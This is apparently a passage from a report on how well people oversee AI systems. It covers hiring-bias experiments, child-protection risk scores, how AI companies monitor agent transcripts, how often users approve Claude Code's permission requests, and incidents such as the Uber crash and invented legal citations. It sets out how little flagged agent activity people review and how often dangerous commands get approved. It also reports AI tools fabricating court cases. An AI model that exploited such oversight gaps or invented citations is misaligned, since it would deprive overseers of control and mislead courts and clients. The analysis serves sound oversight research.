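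Half of the participant groups took an implicit association test before shortlisting, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort faces or names and words such as "capable" or "unskilled" as fast as they can, and their speed indicates which groups they associate with high status. The University of Washington announced that bias dropped by 13 percent when people took the test first. In the paper, this figure is an increase of about 13 percentage points in the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. The preference for Asian candidates for badly paid jobs fell by a similar amount.

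That is weak support for using the test as training. The order of the tasks affected how participants treated well-paid and badly paid jobs overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant effect of task order on how strongly people followed the AI. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes in general without making them better at resisting a biased recommendation. Participants' scores on the test also did not help predict their choices.

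### Why one group followed the AI so much more

In both experiments, recommendations moved choices towards the groups that the AI favoured, and human review did not reliably remove the bias. The Americans followed the AI more strongly, reaching up to 90 percent, compared with 55 percent for the professionals in Italy and Germany and 50 percent expected by chance.

Their occupations may explain this. The Europeans worked in hiring or lending, while the largest group of Americans had only a little experience of hiring or managing people. But experience did not help predict the Americans' choices, and the Europeans picked applicants no better than chance. Professionals may still feel more entitled to disagree with software, whether or not they are right. Neither experiment compared professionals with lay people on the same task, so the results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

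Visibility does not explain the gap, because the Europeans followed the generic AI as little as the fair one. If the warning about discrimination had put them off, they would have followed the generic AI less. Something else must have kept them from taking the advice.

Differences in merit probably explain much of the gap. The European applicants differed in education, income, age and interview score, so a decision-maker who disagreed with the AI could usually give a reason.

 

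The American experiment removed such reasons by making the candidates equally good, and a green tick is a convenient way to break a tie. The Europeans had also stated their own preferences before they saw any advice, which may have helped them resist it. Committing to a diagnosis first seems to help doctors in the same way. This is the most plausible explanation for the gap, but nobody has tested it by varying the differences in merit while keeping everything else the same.

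If this is right, a biased recommendation does the most damage when candidates are hard to tell apart. A recruiter might overrule the AI when it ranks a weak candidate above a strong one, yet follow it in every close call. The recruiter could then shut out one group through decisions that are each easy to defend.

### Failing to notice and going along

A biased recommendation can get past an overseer who doesn't see the bias or one who sees it and accepts it. An overseer can also correct a bias without noticing it, simply by preferring someone else:

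| | Follows the recommendation | Chooses someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the bias | Accepts it | Corrects it deliberately |
| Does not notice the bias | Misses it | Corrects it by accident |

Wilson and colleagues recorded participants' choices and asked what they thought of the AI's quality and importance, but did not report asking whether they had noticed a racial bias. In the university's account, Kyra Wilson says that people were "perfectly willing to accept" the AI's biases unless these were obvious. This implies that participants knew about the biases, which the data can't establish because a record of choices shows only what people decided.

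Participants had little chance of noticing a moderate bias, because each saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. A single screen gave only weak evidence of even the severe bias. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time, so it was reasonable for a participant who saw two white men recommended to conclude nothing from it.

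The university's account suggests that people who did not fully follow the severely biased AI may have recognised its bias. A simpler explanation is possible, because if one participant in five ignored the AI for any reason and had no preference between the groups, 90 percent of shortlists would still have matched the AI's bias.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people may find bias easier to resist when it matches familiar stereotypes. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, for instance by favouring white men for well-paid jobs. Their choices shifted by about 49 points when the bias went against these stereotypes. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias and discounted it, but this is a guess because nobody asked them whether they had.

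The Joint Research Centre's design is more informative about whether people accept biased recommendations, because the researchers disclosed the bias. Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and a lack of information can't explain this. But the design does not test whether people can detect bias on their own, and the similar fairness ratings leave some doubt about how many participants took in the warning.

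To separate failing to notice bias from following biased recommendations, researchers have to measure both in the same people. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) came closest to doing this. In the study, 260 participants received either biased or unbiased recommendations about German and Turkish applicants. About 60 percent did not notice the bias. According to Wilson and colleagues, people who did notice it relied less on the recommendations. This suggests that noticing helps, although people who were sceptical of the AI from the start may have been both more likely to notice the bias and less likely to follow the recommendations.

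A stronger design would give everyone the same biased system but tell only a randomly chosen half about the bias. If the informed half followed the system less, this would suggest that people follow biased recommendations partly because they are unaware of the bias. Any remaining influence on people who understood the warning would mean that they accepted the bias. Asking participants to flag suspect recommendations, and including an unbiased system, would also show how often they raise false alarms. None of the experiments described here combined these features.

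Statistics covering many cases would help overseers who can't see a pattern of discrimination. Overseers who see the pattern but think the company wants it need clear instructions, and probably a manager who will support them when an override costs money.

### The case for human review

These results don't show that employers should remove people from the process. In the American experiment, participants without AI treated equally qualified candidates about equally, so the bias in the later shortlists came mainly from the recommendations. Under severe bias, participants' choices produced an impact ratio of about 0.58, slightly fairer than the 0.50 that following every recommendation would have produced. In Italy and Germany, people's reluctance to follow the AI limited how much the generic system's strong bias toward men affected the final decisions, but it also limited the benefit of the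 fair system.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) provides more direct support. It scored the gender balance of sets of job candidates, with higher scores meaning fairer results. An AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 after recruiters reviewed the recommendations and 0.813 when recruiters searched for candidates themselves. The fairest sets came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then also did their own search.

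This is good evidence that reviewers can improve an outcome, but they may not have detected anything. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment slightly favoured women when they worked alone. Recruiters with the same preference would make a male-dominated list more balanced by accident, but would make a female-dominated list less balanced.

An employer can use people's unaided decisions to check an AI for bias without relying on anyone to notice it. Both main experiments revealed the AI's influence by comparing people who had recommendations with people who had none. A large employer could similarly have recruiters assess a random sample of applicants before seeing any score, then compare those decisions with the ones they make with the AI's help. If a gap between groups of applicants appeared only with the AI, the employer would have reason to investigate the system, even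 if every recruiter thought its recommendations looked fine.

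## Records and interviews from systems in use

Organisations that use AI often log what their staff do with its outputs. These logs cover real work, so the stakes are real and faults occur at their natural rate. The easiest figure to calculate from them is the override rate, the share of outputs that people reject or change.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose interview software scores 1,000 applicants and gets 50 of the scores wrong. One hiring manager catches 80 percent of the wrong scores and rejects about 1 percent of the correct ones. Another rejects 5 percent of all scores at random without opening a file.

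| | Careful manager | Random manager |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores rejected, of 50 | 40 | 2 or 3 |
| Sound scores rejected, of 950 | about 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Override rate | about 5% | 5% |
| Share of overrides that are right | about 80% | 5% |

The two managers look the same in the log because the override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = b × h + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the base rate of wrong outputs, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The log gives only the left-hand side, so even an employer that knows b can't work out h and f from that one number.

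The override rate can still put limits on how well managers detected errors. If a separate check finds that 5 percent of scores are wrong and managers override only 1 percent, they have rejected at most a fifth of the wrong scores, even if every override was right. If they override 20 percent, at least three quarters of their overrides were of correct scores. Managers may have had good reasons for some of those, based on information the software didn't have.

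Trends in override rates are just as hard to interpret. A fall from 8 to 2 percent could mean that the provider fixed the software or that the managers stopped checking. To tell which, the employer needs evidence of which outputs were wrong, from a source other than the managers. A child-protection service in the United States got such evidence by accident.

### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

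In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect child abuse or neglect can call a hotline. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. From August 2016, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool also showed the worker a score from 1 to 20.

The software used county records to estimate, for each child, the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home and the risk that someone would report the child again. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

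Some time later, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating scores because its database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts it used. Other discrepancies came from changes over time in the information about the adults in a case. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated afterwards and examined what the workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports and excluded those the county had to investigate by law and those about families with an open case.

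The workers paid attention to the software. They screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choice of reports changed. After its introduction, they screened in 71 percent of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent.

They also treated wrong scores differently from right ones:

| What the worker saw | What the software should have shown | Share screened in |
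|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All cases, right and wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | about 30% |

Workers dealt best with scores that were too low. They screened in reports that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations suggest that they were right. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers later opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 percent of the others.

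The result was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers screened in reports with these scores about as often as correctly scored ones, except in the highest range. They may have worried more about leaving a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit, or the overestimates may have been smaller and harder to spot.

Even in the highest range, the difference was modest. Workers rejected 43 percent of the unwarranted mandatory labels. If they rejected warranted ones at the same rate as for all reports that deserved the label, about 29 percent, their sensitivity (d') was only about 0.4, close to the rough figure for the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Some of the unwarranted labels may have appeared because the software displayed a removal score of 17 as 18, which no worker could be expected to notice.

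### Why the fault was so informative

The fault gave trained child-protection staff wrong scores about real children, which no researcher could ethically do on purpose. The staff didn't know that anyone would study their decisions. The fault also produced reports with the same displayed score but different correct scores. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have screened in these reports at the same rate, whatever the correct score was.

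Override logs usually lack ground truth, but here the recalculated scores showed what the software should have displayed. This made it possible to identify scores affected by the fault, though even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to whether a particular child is in danger.

It is also unclear whether the workers noticed that the scores were wrong. A worker who decided based on the phone call and the family's file, and barely looked at the score, would also have screened in the underestimated reports more often. The scores clearly influenced some decisions, since screening patterns changed when the software was introduced, but they may have mattered mostly in other cases.

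The study also does not report that any worker identified the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered it if the screen had listed the facts behind each score, though the list might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. Correcting a wrong output is different from recognising a malfunction, as the experiment with heart recordings also found.

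The conditions favoured the workers because the fault did not affect their evidence. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's database, which still held the correct family history. In the dermatology experiment, by contrast, the AI tended to fail on the questions that doctors also found hard. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score in front of them, would do as well.

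### Racial disparities at the same hotline

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues used the hotline's records to ask how its workers affected racial disparities. The county then told the team that it used different data for its own analyses, partly because one of the variables that identified children contained errors. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with the county's preferred data and found these screen-in rates:

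| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the disparity the software alone would have caused. If not being investigated counts as the favourable outcome, the impact ratio would have been 0.64 for the software alone and was about 0.88 for the workers.

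The records support that conclusion, with two reservations. First, the hypothetical rule would send every child whom the software rated as high risk for investigation. That is 58 percent of all children, more than the workers chose to investigate. A stricter cut-off that led to as many investigations as the workers' decisions did might have left a different gap. Second, the workers' gap hardly changed when the software arrived. They may have kept most of the software's disparity out of their decisions by working much as before, without noticing that its scores were higher for Black children.

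The gap also doesn't show which decisions were discriminatory. Like rearrest figures, the county's records partly reflect the authorities' earlier decisions, so they are a poor measure of how the actual risks to Black and white children compared.

One result reversed between the two analyses. In the first, the software alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers were right for 46.5 percent. In the second, the figures were 48.4 percent for the software and 50.4 percent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. They add that workers were not trying to predict the outcomes that the software predicts, and that its predictions can influence those outcomes. Anyone who reads an override log therefore has to ask which cases the analysts left out.

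### Disagreement that improved decisions

A low or high override rate can also be misleading about whether software is useful. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) of a similar tool in another US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home. They looked up the score in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

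Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 percent lower in the group with scores. Yet the teams investigated children with high scores no more often with the tool than without it. They carried out about the same number of investigations but chose different families, and more of the children they chose were at risk of harm. An analyst who saw only how often the teams followed high scores could have concluded that they were ignoring the tool.

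The notes the teams wrote during their discussions give some idea of what happened. The teams seem to have paid more attention to things the software did not consider well when they had the score, such as family structure and recent changes in the light of a family's history. Notes made at the time are better evidence of people's reasoning than interviews months later, though they contain only what someone chose to write down.

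The trial bears indirectly on detection, because it measured the effect of having a score and the teams were not looking for faulty scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams probably did better with the tool than the scores alone would have, so a rule forcing them to follow high scores would have removed some of the benefit.

### How much agent activity people review at AI companies

The social workers looked at every report, but AI developers now have far more activity to oversee than people could read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Other AI systems read the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious ones, and people look at a small selection of these.

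Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bring together what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about this. The trade publication IT Brief UK gives further details of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents. Together they give this picture:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 50 to 100 million a week (inferred) | Tens of millions in five months |
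| Flagged by AI monitors | About 100,000 a week | Not given |
| Passed to people | About 50 a week | About 1,000 in five months |
| Share of all transcripts passed to people | 1 in 1 to 2 million | 1 in 10,000 to 100,000 |

The Anthropic total is an estimate based on the company's statement that its monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand. It covers only the company's most-used internal platform, and the information on flags and on human reviews comes from separate documents. Even a large error would not change the conclusion that people read almost none of the activity. The OpenAI figure probably overstates how much unprompted misbehaviour people reviewed, because many of the 1,000 cases were tests by OpenAI staff.

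None of these shares measures what fraction of problems people miss. About 99,950 flagged transcripts a week never reach a person. Reading more of them would reveal no more serious problems if Anthropic's filters put all of those among the 50 transcripts that people read. But if even one in a thousand of the unread transcripts contained a real problem, people would miss about 100 problems a week, twice the number of transcripts they review.

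OpenAI employees sometimes report worrying behaviour themselves, and according to IT Brief UK, the company says its monitor had flagged every interaction they reported. This is encouraging but only a partial check, because employees and the monitor may both notice the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones.

Most of this review also happens after the AI has acted. Anthropic says its reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week after it is created, which is soon enough to find a pattern but often too late to stop an action. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers at either company detect problems, and they propose planting flaws to measure this.

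### How often users approve an agent's requests

Users of AI agents make many small oversight decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

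The 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't show how well users detect bad requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if the other 3 were bad. Users rejected a much larger share of the plans that Claude Code proposed, 39 percent. But people may turn down a sound plan because they want something else, so this figure doesn't measure detection either.

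Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a programming session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Ordinary users reject 3 percent of all requests. If the testers would have rejected safe requests at that rate, their d' would be about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5, which would mean that they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones poorly and needed a lot of evidence before refusing one.

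Detection was worse late in a session. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This drop resembles the vigilance decrement and is some of the most direct evidence that people checking an AI agent become less careful with repetition. It is not conclusive, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

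The 13.6 percent figure may understate how well real users do. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated check that replaces most of the approval requests. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, but the announcement gives no false-alarm rate, so the comparison is incomplete. Even if real users caught several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve many.

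The 97 percent also excludes actions that users were not asked to approve. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests off.

Users who stop approving each of an AI agent's actions can still oversee it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

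That is plausible, but an interruption, like an override, does not necessarily mean that the user detected an error. In 32 percent of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent users had already received enough help. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

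### What recruiters say about their control

Logs record what people decided but rarely why, and they don't capture any influence that came before the decision. Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but people can describe only what they noticed, remember and are willing to admit. For example, a recruiter can't tell an interviewer about errors they missed.

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, mostly general tools such as ChatGPT or features built into recruitment software. The interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire so that they would describe particular events and not just opinions.

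The recruiters believed they had the final say. Many said the AI made no decisions or did only low-level tasks. But they also described using AI to define the qualifications for a job, draw up the criteria for judging interviews and summarise conversations with candidates. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information recruiters use before they know they are making a decision.

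If an AI summary left out an applicant's best answer and a recruiter turned the applicant down after reading the summary, an override log would not show the error, because the software made no recommendation to override. The recruiter would also have no sign that anything was missing. Someone would have to compare the summary with the recording to find the error, and a recruiter who regards summarising as a minor task has little reason to do that.

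Many recruiters said they were pushed into using AI by their managers, the need to work faster and the large number of applications that candidates had written with AI. They reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and according to the study, recruiters are losing skills, particularly junior ones. The hotline workers had learned to judge cases without a score, which probably helped them. If the study is right, recruiters risk losing that ability to judge without AI.

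These interviews are better evidence of how recruiters see their work than of how much AI changes their decisions. The researchers inferred AI's influence from what participants told them and did not compare hires made with and without it. The sample may also be unusual, because recruiters with something to hide were probably less likely to take part. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, interviewed 19 of them, and found three more participants by other means. Three of the 22 participants withheld details because of company policy.

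An overseer may recognise the AI's influence and still not object to it. The European professionals, for example, told the Joint Research Centre that they represented their employer's point of view.

### Graders who did the AI's job again

Researchers can avoid relying on distant memories by giving people an oversight task and discussing it with them right afterwards. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* did this with 12 people with grading experience, six of them computer science students and six of them psychologists (doctoral students or postdocs). Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer, with a sample solution for reference.

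The participants knew that their job was to oversee the AI, but most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient. One participant said they fell back into "old habits" because the answers were laid out like the exams they had graded before. Another thought they knew too little about the AI to do anything else.

Their instinct was reasonable, since forming their own answer first seemed to protect the doctors in the experiments. But working this way saves no work, and when time is short, the answers left until last go unchecked.

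On reflection, participants preferred to check only some of the tests. They suggested checking those with no points or full points, those with unusual answers, and those of students whom the AI had narrowly failed. Some also mentioned choosing the tests that were easiest or most fun to check. Each choice leaves some errors unexamined. Most would miss, for example, an incorrect middling mark on an ordinary answer.

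Feelings about the students mattered too. One participant concentrated on answers with full points, which seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, but felt bad about taking points away. Another wanted to prevent unfair failures and saw little harm in marks that were too generous. The workshops did not measure how many errors anyone found, and 12 people are too few to show how common each approach is. Two such graders could change different marks in the same pile. Someone who later read only the log of changes might conclude from one grader's changes that the AI was too generous and from the other's that it was too strict.

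## Incidents that overseers missed or caught late

Logs and interviews rarely show what an overseer was looking at when a fault got past them. After a death or a court scandal, investigators can sometimes find out, because they can obtain recordings, phone records and sworn statements. In the five incidents below, the time people had to notice the problem ranged from seconds to years:

| Incident | What was wrong | Time available | Who noticed | Precondition that mainly failed |
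|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving test car, Arizona, 2018 | Unsafe state | 2 to 4 seconds | The operator, too late | Noticing the sign |
| Court papers citing invented cases, Georgia, 2025–26 | Inaccurate outputs | About six months | The state's highest court | Noticing the sign |
| Facial recognition match, Detroit, 2019–20 | Inaccurate output | About ten months | The man police arrested | Interpreting the sign |
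| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, 2010s | Discriminatory outputs | Years | Outsiders, later confirmed by the regulator | Having the information |
| OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, 2026 | Malfunction | Days | Apparently the company under attack | Not established |

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's sensor data with video of the operator in the driver's seat. Uber required operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

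The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
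| 5.6 | First detects the woman, 350 feet ahead | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings her to where an attentive driver would look | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

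The woman was visible. Four days later, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in similar dark clothes and saw them when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. The test was easy because the officer drove at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But after also allowing for the curve and the street lighting, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react in time.

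Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television programme. In the cabin video, the operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The operator told investigators that they were using the car's built-in tablet just before the crash, but its data show no such use. An inquiry that relied on interviews might have concluded that the tablet had distracted the operator.

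The operator missed the sign, but the car also didn't provide information that could have helped. Uber suppressed braking for that one second because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. In signal detection theory terms, it set a high criterion for emergency braking and relied on the operator to catch hazards the car didn't brake for. Yet the car gave no alert when the second began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

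Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might not have been enough time. Earlier in the same trip, the operator took three seconds to take control after an audible alert that the self-driving system was disengaging. People may react faster to an obstacle, but a distracted overseer needs time to work out what an alert is about. Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had also disabled, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations without help from the driver.

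Uber's supervisors missed signs too. They rarely watched the video from the camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, usually by checking the video after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported this operator, who had received a performance reward a few months earlier, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed the operator's video.

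About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car to record unusual events. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of operators as a contributing factor. When testing resumed, Uber restored the second person and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

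### Invented cases in court papers

Generative AI sometimes invents court decisions with plausible names and references. Anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes that a case doesn't exist, so these errors should be among the easiest to catch. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

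The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the fall and considers the total small. The fall may be less steep than it looks, because the figures for recent quarters may still grow. A copy of the list from early May had 1,398 cases, and Charlotin added 936 in the following months. Only 928 cases date from April or later, so some of the additions must be older decisions.

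The list leaves out fake citations that no court addressed. It also covers many people who are not overseers in any formal sense, because most cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list reached 100 cases in October 2026, but that number includes suspected cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

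Trained readers can also miss invented cases. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, a judgment of 5 May 2026 published by FindLaw, the Supreme Court of Georgia reviewed an order denying a new trial to Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. A prosecutor had used AI to draft the briefs opposing Payne's request and a proposed order for the judge, without checking the citations. The order that the trial court issued in September 2025 was largely the prosecutor's work. The Supreme Court counted nine citations in it to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

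Payne's lawyer had good reason to look for weaknesses in the order but also missed the errors. Law&Crime reports that he apologised to the justices and said he sometimes doesn't read all the cases his opponent cites. The errors came to light when the justices questioned the prosecutor at the appeal hearing. The prosecutor first said they did not believe the citations had been in their draft, then admitted using AI and identified twelve more bad citations in the trial briefs.

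The court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and cancelled the order. It told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written. It also urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, since lawyers may have used AI to prepare them.

An invented citation gets past readers because it looks just like a real one, and they can detect it only by checking another source. Each reader may also assume that someone else has checked, in which case three readers provide much less protection than three independent checks. A judge may expect the prosecutor to have checked the cases, for example, and a defence lawyer may take the judge's signature as a sign that they are real.

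A formal checking procedure doesn't always catch AI errors. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a US judge for a motion containing material invented by AI. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm had rules on AI and a separate process for reviewing citations, but the review missed the errors and the opposing law firm found them. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* puts the number of inaccuracies at about 42.

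Another lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases the brief cited did not exist. Looking up five of them at random would have given the lawyer about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one fake, and looking up ten, about 95 percent. A small sample works well in this case because the fakes were common. If only one of the 60 had been fake, checking ten would have had a one-in-six chance of finding it.

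Lawyers who buy specialist software still face the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent for legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Some of the errors in the Payne case were harder to catch than an invented name, because the cited case existed and someone had to read it to notice that it did not support the argument.

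### A face match in Detroit

Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in custody because Detroit police treated a possible facial recognition match as an identification. In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in the city. The following March, the state police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Williams as a possible match. The document sent to the detectives carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

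The detectives sought confirmation by showing a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out. But the contractor had seen the thief only in the same video. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020. During questioning he held the picture from the shop next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case later that month.

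The detectives had the warning and about ten months to look for other evidence, such as where Williams had been on the day of the theft, but they misinterpreted what they had. The line-up seemed to be a second piece of evidence, but it mostly repeated the first. The software searches for people who resemble the face in the image, so a witness who has seen only that image is quite likely to choose the same person. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches would have the same weakness if both people only compared the same two pictures.

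Williams sued, and Detroit agreed to new rules in a 2024 settlement. Police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before putting someone the software suggested in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could reveal mistakes that the people concerned could never prove.

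### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Officials then reviewed high-risk applications by hand but, according to the report, nobody told them why the model had given an application a high score.

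An official in that position could check a family's papers, but couldn't tell whether the model had selected the family for a legitimate reason. The high score may also have affected how officials read the file, since a missing receipt looks more suspicious when software has already marked the family as a risk. Careful work on each file would not have solved this, because if the model sends more families with foreign backgrounds for review, officials will find more mistakes among them, even if other families make just as many.

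The Dutch data protection authority confirmed in July 2020 that the tax office's treatment of nationality was discriminatory. The tax office should have removed records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined the tax office €2.75 million. The regulator's chairman called the case an example of how unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

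The state secretary responsible for benefits told parliament that she accepted the regulator's conclusions (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The tax administration said it had stopped using the data in the risk model in October 2018 and finished deleting them by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

People higher up in the tax administration had the information that officials lacked. With both the scores and the nationality data, they could have compared groups years earlier. But some of the organisation seems to have regarded nationality as a legitimate warning sign. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) describes a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the tax office had instructed staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk. An overseer given that instruction may see a high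 score for a Turkish applicant as evidence that the model works.

Being on the blacklist also led to a higher risk score in the childcare system, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Officials' prejudices could therefore influence a score that looked objective to other officials, with nothing to show where it came from. The same article says that a parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

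In 2025 the regulator questioned whether more than 50 of the tax administration's other algorithms complied with data protection law, though the tax office considers calling them illegal an exaggeration, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

### An AI evaluation that reached a real company

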